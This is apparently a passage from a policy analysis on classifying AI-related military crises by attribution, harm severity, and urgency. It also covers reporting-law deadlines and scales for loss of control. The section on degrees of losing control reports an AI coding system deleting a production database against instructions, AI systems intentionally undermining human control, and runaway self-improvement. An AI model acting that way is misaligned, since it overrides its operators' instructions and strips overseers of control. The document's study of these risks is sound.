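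If "our AI malfunctioned" is accepted too readily as an explanation, governments that attack on purpose will use it too. In his reply to Sisson, Sun recommends that crisis communication channels include technical checks to distinguish system failures from deliberate hostile acts, but he doesn't explain how the checks would work. To prove its account of the ship, the United States might have had to show China the analyst's exchange with the chatbot. That exchange drew on classified signals intelligence, so American officials would probably refuse to share it.

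### Qi's objection

Better evidence would not resolve every case, because some events involve both governments and nonstate actors. Qi argues in his reply to Chan that the two domains "are not insulated from one another". AI models, data, cloud computing, open-source tools and skilled people all move across borders and between institutions. He concludes that agreements between states are not enough, and that companies, research institutions and international organisations must also take part. Qi was commenting on risks from nonstate actors in general, but his point applies to Sun's classes too.

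All three events support him to some degree. According to Ynet, it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one developed for the US government. The agents in the Hugging Face case belonged to one company and attacked another, and a state government then went to court over it. If the FBI is right, North Korea used a private company's AI tool to rob that company. Schuler describes another case, in which Anthropic stopped an "Iran-linked actor" from using its Claude models to compile information on US naval forces. "Linked" could describe an Iranian officer, a contractor or a sympathiser, and a government might want to respond differently to each.

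However, responsibility still matters when different actors use the same tools, just as it matters who sent the driver when a government spy and a bank robber drive the same model of car. Qi shows that the actor's identity is a poor guide to which technology was involved and who can help to secure it, but not that governments can do without knowing on whose behalf somebody acted. His most practical suggestion comes from public health, where laboratories, companies and national authorities share early warnings of disease. Doctors can start to contain an outbreak before they know where it came from, and companies that share warnings about an AI incident could start to contain it before they know its source.

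Sun's own remark that crises rarely have a one-sided trigger applies only partly to the ship. Several things went wrong, but all on the American side, and China did nothing to provoke the operation. If troops had boarded the ship, Beijing might then have mistaken a blunder for a deliberate provocation. So an event that begins with one initiator may have several by the time it becomes a crisis.

### Recording the cause in separate fields

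Officials could use separate fields to record the actor, the intent, the technical cause and their own confidence, rather than forcing each event into one class. They could then revise each entry as evidence arrives.

A friendly-fire accident in Kuwait shows why separate labels for intent and technical cause might help. New Lines Magazine reports that Kuwait acknowledged the friendly fire but gave no details of how it happened while an investigation was under way. Anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti-operated fighter jet, but most observers suspected a Patriot missile, whose software is supposed to recognise American and allied aircraft. An official could have immediately entered "unintended" for the intent, with high confidence, and left the technical cause open. With only one label, the official would have had to wait or guess whether the software was at fault.

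Single labels are also hard to correct. After an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics quickly blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported on 18 March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Military Times, citing CNN's sources on the preliminary findings, reported that the military had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder also reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school.

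The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. On 2 May, more than six weeks after Albergotti's article, the AI-written summary in the monitor's entry *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) still attributed what appears to be the same strike to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". Anyone counting from that entry would add over 160 deaths to the total for faulty AI, although the later reporting points to people who failed to update or check a file.

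Some existing databases come closer to using separate fields. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports, has an entry on a June 2025 accident that involved an unmanned naval vessel and threw a boat's captain into the water. The entry lists the alleged developers separately from the organisations that deployed the system, and it gives both software failures and human error as causes. The database created the entry a year after the accident, which shows that such records can be slow to appear.

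Here is such a record for the Chinese ship, based on what the public knew in early December 2026. "Moderate" confidence means several unnamed sources agree and no official has confirmed or denied their account. "Low" means the entry is an inference.

| Field | Entry | Confidence | What could change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An analyst at US Special Operations Command, and the officers who prepared to board the ship | Moderate | An official account of who approved the operation |
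| Intent | The officers meant to board the ship | Moderate | Evidence that they were only rehearsing or keeping the option open |
| Intent | The analyst did not mean to circulate a false report | Low | Evidence that the analyst doubted the chatbot's answer |
| Technical cause | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, for unknown reasons | Moderate for the error | The chatbot's name, a log of the exchange, or proof of what the ship carried |

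The record needs two lines for intent, because the officers acted deliberately on a report that the analyst had probably got wrong by accident. Sun's classes can't express that combination. The table also shows that the most useful fact to learn next is whether the chatbot misread the manifest, drew a bad inference from the intercepts, or made something up. Engineers could find this out from a log of the exchange.

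If an honest official had filled in the same record on the morning of the operation, before anyone took a second look, they would have named the ship's operator as the actor, entered "intentional" for the intent, and left the technical cause blank because nothing seemed to have malfunctioned. They would probably have recorded high confidence, since the intelligence had come in the usual format. Separate fields would not have prevented the mistake, and they might have made the record look more thorough.

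Adding a field for each entry's source could have helped. The official would have had to write "one analyst, using a chatbot" next to the claim about the cargo, which might have prompted somebody to check it before the aircraft took off. A source field would also make it harder to count the same claim more than once, for instance when five newspapers repeat one CNN article.

The extra detail makes ranking harder. Suppose the form allows four entries for the actor (Sun's two kinds of actor, none and unknown), three for intent and five for the technical cause. That gives 60 combinations, even before adding confidence levels, and public reports of military AI incidents are so few that most combinations would have no cases. Analysts would have to group the records by one field at a time, for example by taking all cases with a government actor. They could still recover something like Sun's classes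 when needed, and count uncertain cases separately.

Governments would also be tempted to record everything their own forces did as "unintended". To counter this, each side would fill in its own record, so that both can see where they differ. If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington and Beijing could have agreed at once on who the actor was and argued only about why the Americans did it.

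## How can the harm of an AI crisis be rated?

Sun wants to rank crises by potential harm but offers no scale for it. Anyone building one has to choose which kinds of harm count, decide how many levels to use, and define each level with an anchor, a concrete description such as a number of deaths. Without anchors, an official in Washington and one in Beijing can both call an event "severe" and mean quite different things.

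### From a list of harms to a five-level scale

Several of the scales now used for AI come from work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible and intangible. Outsiders can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a death, a wrecked car or lost income. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, is harder to establish, and reasonable people often disagree about whether it happened. Hoffmann and Frase separated the two so that people could at least count deaths and damage consistently. They count a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. They left severity to a later version of the framework.

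CSET's annotators had already tried out some levels of harm on 100 incidents, and the results are in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* taxonomy. In that taxonomy, "severe" harm includes the death of a small number of people, and "critical" harm includes the death of many. The twelve deaths on the ferry could count as either.

Simon Mylius replaced such words with numbers where he could. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a scale that takes ten kinds of harm from CSET's work and adds measurable criteria for each level. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, then adapted the CSET framework and a 2024 version of Mylius's scale for a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Here are four of the study's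 ten columns, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Brief local power cut | Slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
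| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse |

The other six columns cover property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. "Casualties" normally includes the wounded, but level 2 already covers severe injuries without deaths, so level 3 most naturally means 1 to 99 deaths.

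On this scale, the ferry accident gets a 3 for physical harm. The missile strike on the Iranian school, which killed more than 150 people, gets a 4.

For each risk, the experts in the study distributed 100 points across the five levels. An expert who expected moderate damage but feared much worse could put 70 points on level 3 and 10 on level 5.

### Where the anchors disagree

If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a round figure close to those that American regulators use, the threshold for "catastrophic" harm is a hundred times higher for deaths than for financial loss. The physical threshold is a million deaths, equal to $10 trillion, while the financial threshold is $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, which the physical column puts at level 4.

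The mismatch appears only at the top. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of deaths gives the price that the scale implicitly puts on a life:

- Level 3 begins at $1 million or one death, which makes $1 million per life.
- Level 4 begins at $100 million or 100 deaths, again $1 million per life.
- Level 5 begins at $100 billion or a million deaths, only $100,000 per life.

Most of the scale's problems are in the physical column. Level 4 there runs from 100 deaths to a million, a 10,000-fold range, while level 4 for money covers a 100-fold range. A border clash that kills 150 soldiers therefore gets the same rating as a war that kills 900,000 people. That may be acceptable in a survey about AI in general, but officials trying to stop clashes from turning into wars need ratings that distinguish the two.

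The financial column also has a gap. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. They tested the scale on six experts, who found this threshold too low because estimates of the yearly damage from some risks already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided it would burden the experts without making the results much more precise.

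For military crises, a sixth level would be worth the burden. Level 4 could stop at 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and a new level 5 could run from there to a million deaths or $1 trillion. Levels 3 to 5 would each cover a 100-fold range in both deaths and dollars. The implied price of a life would still be a tenth of the illustrative figure, but it would stay at $1 million throughout.

Some of the wording also does not match the numbers. The full anchor for catastrophic financial loss is "economic collapse to global economic collapse". Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, which would rate as catastrophic for property, but the American economy did not collapse. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would rate as severe for physical harm.

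Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They add that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. They report that experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, but a reader can't tell how much of that probability concerns mass death rather than a year of large financial losses from cybercrime. In a forecasting tournament they cite for comparison, a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people.

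### How the MIT tracker rates incidents

The Delphi scale is for harms that might happen. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model and a closely related scale to rate events already reported to the AI Incident Database. In the version that Mylius describes, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates each harm in a separate step without seeing the rest of the text, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's current *Harm Taxonomy* page, the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other.

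Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data from June 2026. Each incident had 30 ratings from 0 to 5, because the model rated ten kinds of harm in three ways:

- *Direct* harm comes straight from the incident. For the ferry, this would include the twelve deaths.
- *Indirect* harm is secondary, such as lost trade while the port is closed.
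- *Inferred* harm is what the model concludes from the description. If the reports mention a collision but no repair bill, it can still infer property damage.

The bottom of the scale is ambiguous. Giudici and colleagues use 0 for no recorded harm in their main analysis, but level 1 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm. The repository has added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation to its scale, which now covers 13 kinds of harm.

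Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it misses harm that builds up over many events. The repository's own example is job loss. The tracker would also miss an arms race that gradually cuts the time for checking a warning from 30 minutes to three.

### Why the levels cannot be added

Someone who has ten or thirteen ratings for each incident will want to turn them into one number. Consider two invented incidents. In the first, a gang uses an AI model to steal $20 million from a bank's customers, leaks the personal data of 50,000 of them and incites violence against thousands. In the second, a fault in an AI system that recommends drug doses kills 200 patients, and the hospitals pay $500,000 to replace the software. Under the Delphi anchors, four of the columns look like this:

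| Incident | Physical | Financial | Privacy | Malicious content | Sum | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Dosing fault | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The fraud is worse if the levels are added up, but the dosing fault is worse if only the highest level counts. Most people would probably consider the 200 deaths worse. In the sum, those deaths add only three points to the lowest possible rating, while the data leak and the incitement add two points each, for a total of four.

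The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Because the scale is ordinal, its five levels could just as well be numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the larger numbers, the fraud gets 301 points and the dosing fault 1,012, which reverses the result even though the ratings are the same.

Averages have the same defect, and they also depend on how many kinds of harm are rated. An incident rated 4 for physical harm and 1 for everything else averages 1.3 over ten kinds of harm but 1.23 over thirteen, so it would seem milder even though the harm was the same.

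Unlike harm levels, deaths and dollars can be added across incidents. If ten accidents kill 50 people each, 500 people have died. An incident record should therefore keep the original figures next to the levels, because nobody can recover them from a level of 3 or 4.

### Taking the highest level

MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the Delphi study, told its experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe one. The MIT AI Risk Repository also has a chart of incidents by their highest rating in any category. With this method, raters don't have to assume how much worse each level is than the one below, and an incident with many minor harms can't rank above one that killed hundreds of people.

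Taking the maximum across columns requires the columns to match, so that a 4 for money is about as bad as a 4 for deaths. A fraud that costs $150 million gets a 4, whereas an accident that kills 90 people gets a 3. If a life is valued at $10 million, the accident is six times as bad. Mylius says of his own scale that he does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories", but taking the maximum across its columns assumes that equivalence.

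The rule also doesn't account for how many kinds of harm an incident caused, so an incident rated 4 in one category ties with an incident rated 4 in five. The MIT AI Risk Repository partly makes up for this with a separate page, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, for incidents that caused serious harm of several kinds.

### Ranks and zonoids

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistic for ordinal ratings, called AIH, that compares whole categories of harm. The analyst ranks the levels of harm and calculates the share of a category's incidents that falls at or below each level. Plotting each level's rank against that share gives a curve, and AIH is the area under it. A category has a higher AIH when a larger share of its incidents is at high levels.

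The method is meant to avoid any assumption about distances, but it doesn't. Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of an older index from cybersecurity, which measures average rank. With *M* levels and an average rank of *r*, the area works out as

AIH = (*r* − ½) / *M*.

AIH therefore orders categories as a plain average of the level numbers would, which treats all steps between levels as equal. Suppose one category has ten incidents at level 3 for physical harm, and another has five at level 1 and five at level 5. Both have an average rank of 3 and an AIH of 0.5, although the incidents in the first category killed at most 990 people and those in the second killed more than five million.

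In their main experiment, Vei and colleagues ranked groups of victims instead of levels of harm, with artists lowest and the general public highest. With that order, which they offered only as an illustration, political and economic harms had the highest AIH, at 0.85. Swapping a few neighbouring groups at random hardly changed the ranking of harms, but under the most extreme orders, the AIH of political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The method is therefore robust to small disagreements about whose suffering matters most, but not to large ones, which are quite likely between rival governments.

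Lorenz zonoids are more complicated. Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unequal incomes are, by plotting the share of the total that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. A zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. Giudici and colleagues use it to keep direct, indirect and inferred harm separate. For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 on each of these three measures, then calculate how unevenly the counts are spread across the levels.

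On one of the two main indices, environmental harm scores highest (0.461) and malicious content lowest (0.359). The same data give nearly the opposite ranking on AIH, the score for direct harm, where malicious content is highest and environmental harm lowest.

Almost all incidents are rated 1 for environmental harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident has a higher rating for direct environmental damage. The index for environmental harm is therefore practically at its limit of 0.462, the value it would have if every incident were at the same level. The index doesn't depend on which level that is, so moving all the incidents from level 1 to level 5 would leave it unchanged.

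Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. The value for environmental harm mostly reflects how rarely the tracker has found such harm.

An official reporting an incident to another government would do better to send all the ratings and the original counts, with the highest level marked. One incident is clearly worse than another if it is at least as high in every column and higher in one, provided that the raters used the same anchors. If each incident is higher in a different column, somebody has to judge how many leaked records are as bad as a death, and a formula can't replace that judgment. To compare groups of incidents, analysts can report the share at level 4 or above, which stays the same whatever numerical values they assign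 to the levels.

### Rating what nearly happened

A near miss does no harm, so it gets the lowest rating on a scale of actual harm. The American operation against the Chinese ship would get the same rating in every column as a chatbot's misspelling of a name.

CSET's early annotators rated harm that almost occurred as well as harm that did. In CSETv0, harm is "severe" if a few people were killed or "were almost killed", so the severity rating alone doesn't distinguish a collision from a narrow escape. A separate field records whether the incident was a near miss, but the annotators often could not tell. For the 100 incidents, they recorded 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases.

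The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses separate scales for actual and potential harm. Actual harm can be an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, while potential harm can be a hazard or a serious hazard. Separate scales are better for crises than a single scale, because a crisis could then have a low rating for actual harm and a high one for potential harm.

The potential rating depends on how far the rater imagines events going. If the Americans had boarded the ship, found ordinary cargo and left, the result might have been a diplomatic protest. If someone had opened fire, a dozen people might have died. If Chinese warships had come to help, thousands might have died. A rater who always assumes the worst scenario will rate every military mishap as catastrophic.

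One remedy is to always assume that the safeguard that stopped the event had failed but that everything after it worked as usual, and to write that assumption down. Another is to borrow the 100 points from the Delphi study and have each rater divide them among the harm levels. An American official might put 70 points on level 1, 25 on level 3 and 5 on level 4, while a Chinese official puts 30 on level 4. The numbers would be guesses, but the two officials would know that they disagreed about the chance of a battle and could discuss why.

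### A scale for escalation between states

Neither the ten columns in the Delphi study nor the three newer ones in the MIT tracker measure escalation between states. The scales grew out of a public database in which incidents involving self-driving cars, biased hiring software and fraud are more common than incidents involving warships. The tracker's data include notes on national security, but these are separate from the severity ratings. If a drone jams a warship's radar for ten minutes and nobody gets hurt, the incident is rated negligible in every column, even if both fleets then prepare to fight.

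If a harm has no column, raters can't easily use another column for it. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm to AI systems themselves, which also had no column, and told them to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main figures.

A column for escalation could use what governments do in response to an incident as its anchors. Other countries can usually see a government's actions, whereas they can only guess at its intentions. One possible version is:

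| Level | The strongest response by either government |
|---|---|
| 1 | It asks for an explanation through routine channels |
| 2 | It protests formally, recalls its ambassador or breaks off talks |
| 3 | It puts conventional forces on higher alert or moves them towards the other side |
| 4 | It uses force briefly, for example by shooting down a drone or seizing a ship |
| 5 | It begins sustained fighting or puts nuclear forces on higher alert |

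The number of deaths in a crisis is a poor measure of how far it escalated. When Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, 176 people died, which is level 4 for physical harm. Ukraine responded with diplomacy and legal claims, so escalation reached only level 2. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, hostile fire killed one American pilot, which is level 3 for physical harm, but the United States put its nuclear forces on high alert.

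The fifth level, which includes both nuclear alerts and sustained fighting, is the most debatable. Some governments would want to rank the two separately, because a nuclear alert may end within days without a shot being fired, while sustained fighting is certain to kill people. Nuclear alerts can also be secret, in which case the other side would rate the crisis too low.

Another weakness is that a nervous government can raise an incident's rating by overreacting to it. If B mobilises its fleet over a drone that A recalled at once, the incident reaches level 3 because of B's decision. Recording each government's response separately would at least show when this has happened.

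Escalation also differs from the other columns because it is mostly a danger of harm, and any deaths would come later. An analyst who counts a military alert as harm already done, and then adds the deaths that might follow, counts the same danger twice. The column therefore belongs with potential harm.

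## What makes a risk urgent, and how should urgency and harm be combined?

Two risks rated equally harmful can need attention at very different times, so ranking them by harm alone is not enough. Sun also wants to rank risks by urgency, a word people use to mean several different things.

### Three meanings of urgency

Urgency can refer to any of these:

- *Onset*: how soon the risk can arise.
- *Growth*: how fast the harm increases once it has begun.
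- *Decision time*: how long people have to choose a response before it stops making a difference.

These meanings of urgency often conflict. Suppose country A is about to buy AI software to interpret its missile-warning radar. The risk is among A's least urgent by onset, because the software won't enter service for eight years, but among its most urgent by growth, because a false warning could lead to a launch within an hour. Decision time depends on who is deciding. An officer who sees the warning will have minutes, while the officials who could write a manual check into the contract have until A signs it next month, after which every change will cost more.

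Growth matters most when harm multiplies. A fraud that costs its victims $100,000 a day will have cost them $200,000 after two days and $500,000 after five. A malicious program that starts on 1,000 computers and doubles every six hours will be on 256,000 after two days. After five days it would be on more than a billion, unless it ran out of vulnerable machines first.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI company's earlier model made its research two to three times faster and its new model makes it ten times faster. Each improvement speeds up the next until nobody can control the process. The paper recommends that the US government staff a hotline with specialists, run regular drills and set the triggers for an emergency plan in advance. These measures let officials make some decisions before the emergency, when they still have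 time. Preparing for a crisis can therefore be urgent even when its onset is years away, if officials will have little time to decide once it begins.

Onset, growth and decision time all affect the loss from acting later, but none of them measures it. For example, a solar storm due tonight has an early onset and grows quickly, but if A has already grounded its drones, A loses nothing by postponing a meeting about the storm until next week.

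### Deadlines in reporting laws

Lawmakers have already had to rank incidents by urgency, because laws that require companies to report incidents must set deadlines. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets them for signatories that make the most capable general-purpose AI models. American states and China have their own rules.

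| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or later in practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
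| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027, as scheduled | 72 hours |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others |

Under the EU Code, a company has ten days to report a death and only two to report a failed power grid, even if the failure kills nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the deadlines as depending on severity, but they make more sense as a ranking by how quickly the harm grows. A failed grid does more damage every day, and the same model may be running in other grids, whereas a faster report can't save someone who has already died. This doesn't fully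 explain the deadlines, because a faulty model that has killed one patient could kill another within the ten days.

California's 24-hour deadline is based on decision time. It applies when an incident threatens lives, so the authorities may still be able to prevent deaths. In China, the deadline for the first report depends mainly on who is reporting, and the seriousness of the incident determines how quickly the report moves up the hierarchy. When a critical infrastructure operator reports an incident in the top two of four grades, the supervising department has half an hour to inform the national authorities. The criteria for the grades are partly numerical. For instance, a leak of personal data on 100 million people belongs in the top grade. The Chinese measures cover cybersecurity incidents in general and don't single out AI.

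If the same AI fault took down part of a power grid in China and the United States at the same time, officials in Beijing might know within hours. A Californian developer could have 15 days to report it, and would report to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the federal officials who use the incident channel with China.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) recommends a common deadline of about 72 hours. A single deadline would be easier to agree on, but it would remove the ranking and be too long for the fastest incidents. In 72 hours, the program that doubles every six hours would spread from 1,000 computers to about four million.

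#### When the clock starts

Every EU reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of something, so a company that takes three months to discover an intrusion can still report it on time. Under the Code, the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. But it must report a reasonable suspicion rather than wait for proof.

The Code lets companies report in stages, which suits the slow pace of attribution. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model and the planned response. The root cause and data on near misses can come later. The company updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, but a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has told the authorities.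 A provider that wants to repair a dangerous fault at once therefore has another reason to report early.

After receiving a report under Article 73, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. For an ordinary serious incident, the authority's response can therefore come 22 days after the provider discovers the incident. Even in the two-day category, it can take nine days.

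#### What is in force

Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is unclear which providers, if any, would have to report under Article 73. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission consulted on draft Article 73 guidance in September 2025 but had not finalized it by the summer of 2026.

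The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and the Hugging Face break-in has drawn attention to them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The closest category in the Code is a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. Incidents at AI labs are the first enforcement test of the EU's rules, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

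The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American state laws apply to companies that develop AI models. None of these laws would have made the US military report its near miss with the Chinese ship.

### Degrees of losing control

Switching off an AI system stops some harms but not others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use this difference in a scale for loss of control, which covers how severe an event is and how persistent, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting the harm means stopping both the system's further actions and whatever the system has already set in motion. If an AI system has helped to release a pathogen, shutting the system down will not stop the epidemic.

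Their scale has three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation.

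Persistence could help to measure urgency, because acting early matters most when the harm can't be stopped later. But the graph published by Stix and colleagues doesn't measure persistence separately from severity. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used that estimate for both severity and persistence, so a disaster that ends in a day gets the same position as one that lasts for years and does the same total damage. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so none is small enough to count as a deviation. Real incidents so far have mostly been much smaller, and the scale is little help in ranking them.

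How urgent an event looks depends partly on how loss of control is defined. The EU Code defines it as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after being told to change nothing, which fits the Code's definition but not the report's. An official who applied the Code's definition without distinguishing degrees would get a great many alarms, but under the report's definition an alarm might come only when it was too late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree in both severity and timing. It notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a case of loss of control, and it cites a scheme of warning levels from 0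 to 5.

Losing control of a part doesn't always mean losing control of the whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the *Titanic* as an example. Some passengers lost their luggage and any hope of reaching New York on time, but survived and still got to America. Similarly, A can lose control of one drone and still command its fleet. But if the fault is in the station that controls every drone, the loss spreads to the whole fleet, and the problem is much more urgent even before anybody gets hurt.

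The right response also depends on whether the system is working against its operators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, and escalating measures when an AI system intentionally undermines human control. One of its accidental cases is a group of AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. People then have practically no time to decide, so the only useful decision is to install an automatic cut-off beforehand.

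### Sisson's three methods and Sun's hybrid

One of Sisson's methods of setting priorities measures onset, though she does not use the word "urgency" for any of them. She raises an objection to each method.

The usual formula for risk is probability times seriousness. She objects that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of such crises.

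One measure of urgency is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system, such as surveillance or cyber tools, could cause a crisis. The type with the most scenarios gets the most attention. Sisson objects that nobody can foresee every scenario, so the weights will be incomplete. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios. "A drone misidentifies a ship" is one scenario, or four if day, night, fog and glare are listed separately. A long list of very unlikely scenarios can also outweigh a single scenario that happens every year.

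*Technological maturity.* The systems closest to military use come first. This requires predictions about how fast products will develop, which analysts must keep updating.

Governments can use any of these methods alone, combine them, or weight them by the expected harm to civilians. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, but she doesn't think this excuses inaction. Kahl would use all three to organise his joint taxonomy, under the names "risk, volume, and time".

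Sun finds maturity the most practical of the three because it directs attention to systems that are about to be deployed, but he worries that an "immature" technology may suddenly come into use. He therefore proposes giving priority to mature applications in the near term while continuing to monitor emerging ones. He still thinks scenarios can help focus joint exercises on particular places, such as contested waters.

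The hybrid is sensible, but it lacks a rule for moving a technology from the monitoring list to the priority list. Governments could agree on a visible trigger, such as the first field test or the first large order. They would also need to consider harm, because a system that jams radars and one that orders spare parts can be equally mature but differ in how much harm they could cause.

A more serious problem is that maturity indicates only how soon a risk could arise. A's missile-warning software would stay on the monitoring list for years, although the cheapest time to add a manual check is before A signs the contract next month. By the time the software is mature enough for the priority list, A will have made the most important decision years earlier.

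### Ranking three invented risks

An example with numbers shows how much the choice of method matters. A defence ministry is considering three risks for the coming year:

- *Risk A* is an intelligence error like the one about the Chinese ship.
- *Risk B* is an attack on a power grid by a nonstate actor.
- *Risk C* is AI interference with the command of nuclear forces.

Harm is in arbitrary units that can be added and multiplied, unlike levels on an ordinal scale. The last two columns show the share of harm the ministry could prevent by starting work now and by starting in six months. All the figures are invented.

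| Risk | Yearly probability | Harm if it happens | Preventable if work starts now | Preventable if work starts later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intelligence error | 0.20 | 50 | 60% | 10% |
| B: attack on a power grid | 0.10 | 200 | 50% | 40% |
| C: interference with nuclear command | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 30% | 10% |

In this story, waiting makes A harder to address because analysts are just starting to use chatbots, and a rule that somebody must check the results is easier to introduce before they form habits. Waiting makes little difference for B because the grid's operators can install backup equipment almost as well in six months.

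Expected harm is probability times harm. The gain from acting now multiplies this by the difference between the two preventable shares:

gain = probability × harm × (share if now − share if later)

For A, this is 0.20 × 50 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Gain from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | **5** |
| B | 200 | **20** | 2 |
| C | **10,000** | 5 | 1 |

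Each risk comes first in one column. C would do the most harm if it happened, B does the most harm on average, and A is the most urgent, meaning that the ministry loses the most by waiting to act on it.

Which column the ministry should follow depends on whether it will deal with the risks it postpones. Suppose it can start on only one risk now but will deal with the other two in six months. Starting with A prevents 14.5 units of expected harm in total: 6 from A, 8 from B and 0.5 from C. Starting with B prevents 11.5, and starting with C prevents 10.5. But if the ministry never deals with the other two, it should choose B, which prevents 10 units, compared with 6 for A and 1.5 for C. Governments often postpone things indefinitely, so the ministry should set a date and a budget for the postponed work before relying on the gain from acting now.

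Costs can also change the order. If the remedy for A costs ten million dollars and the remedy for B costs two million, A's yields a gain of 0.5 per million dollars and B's yields 1.

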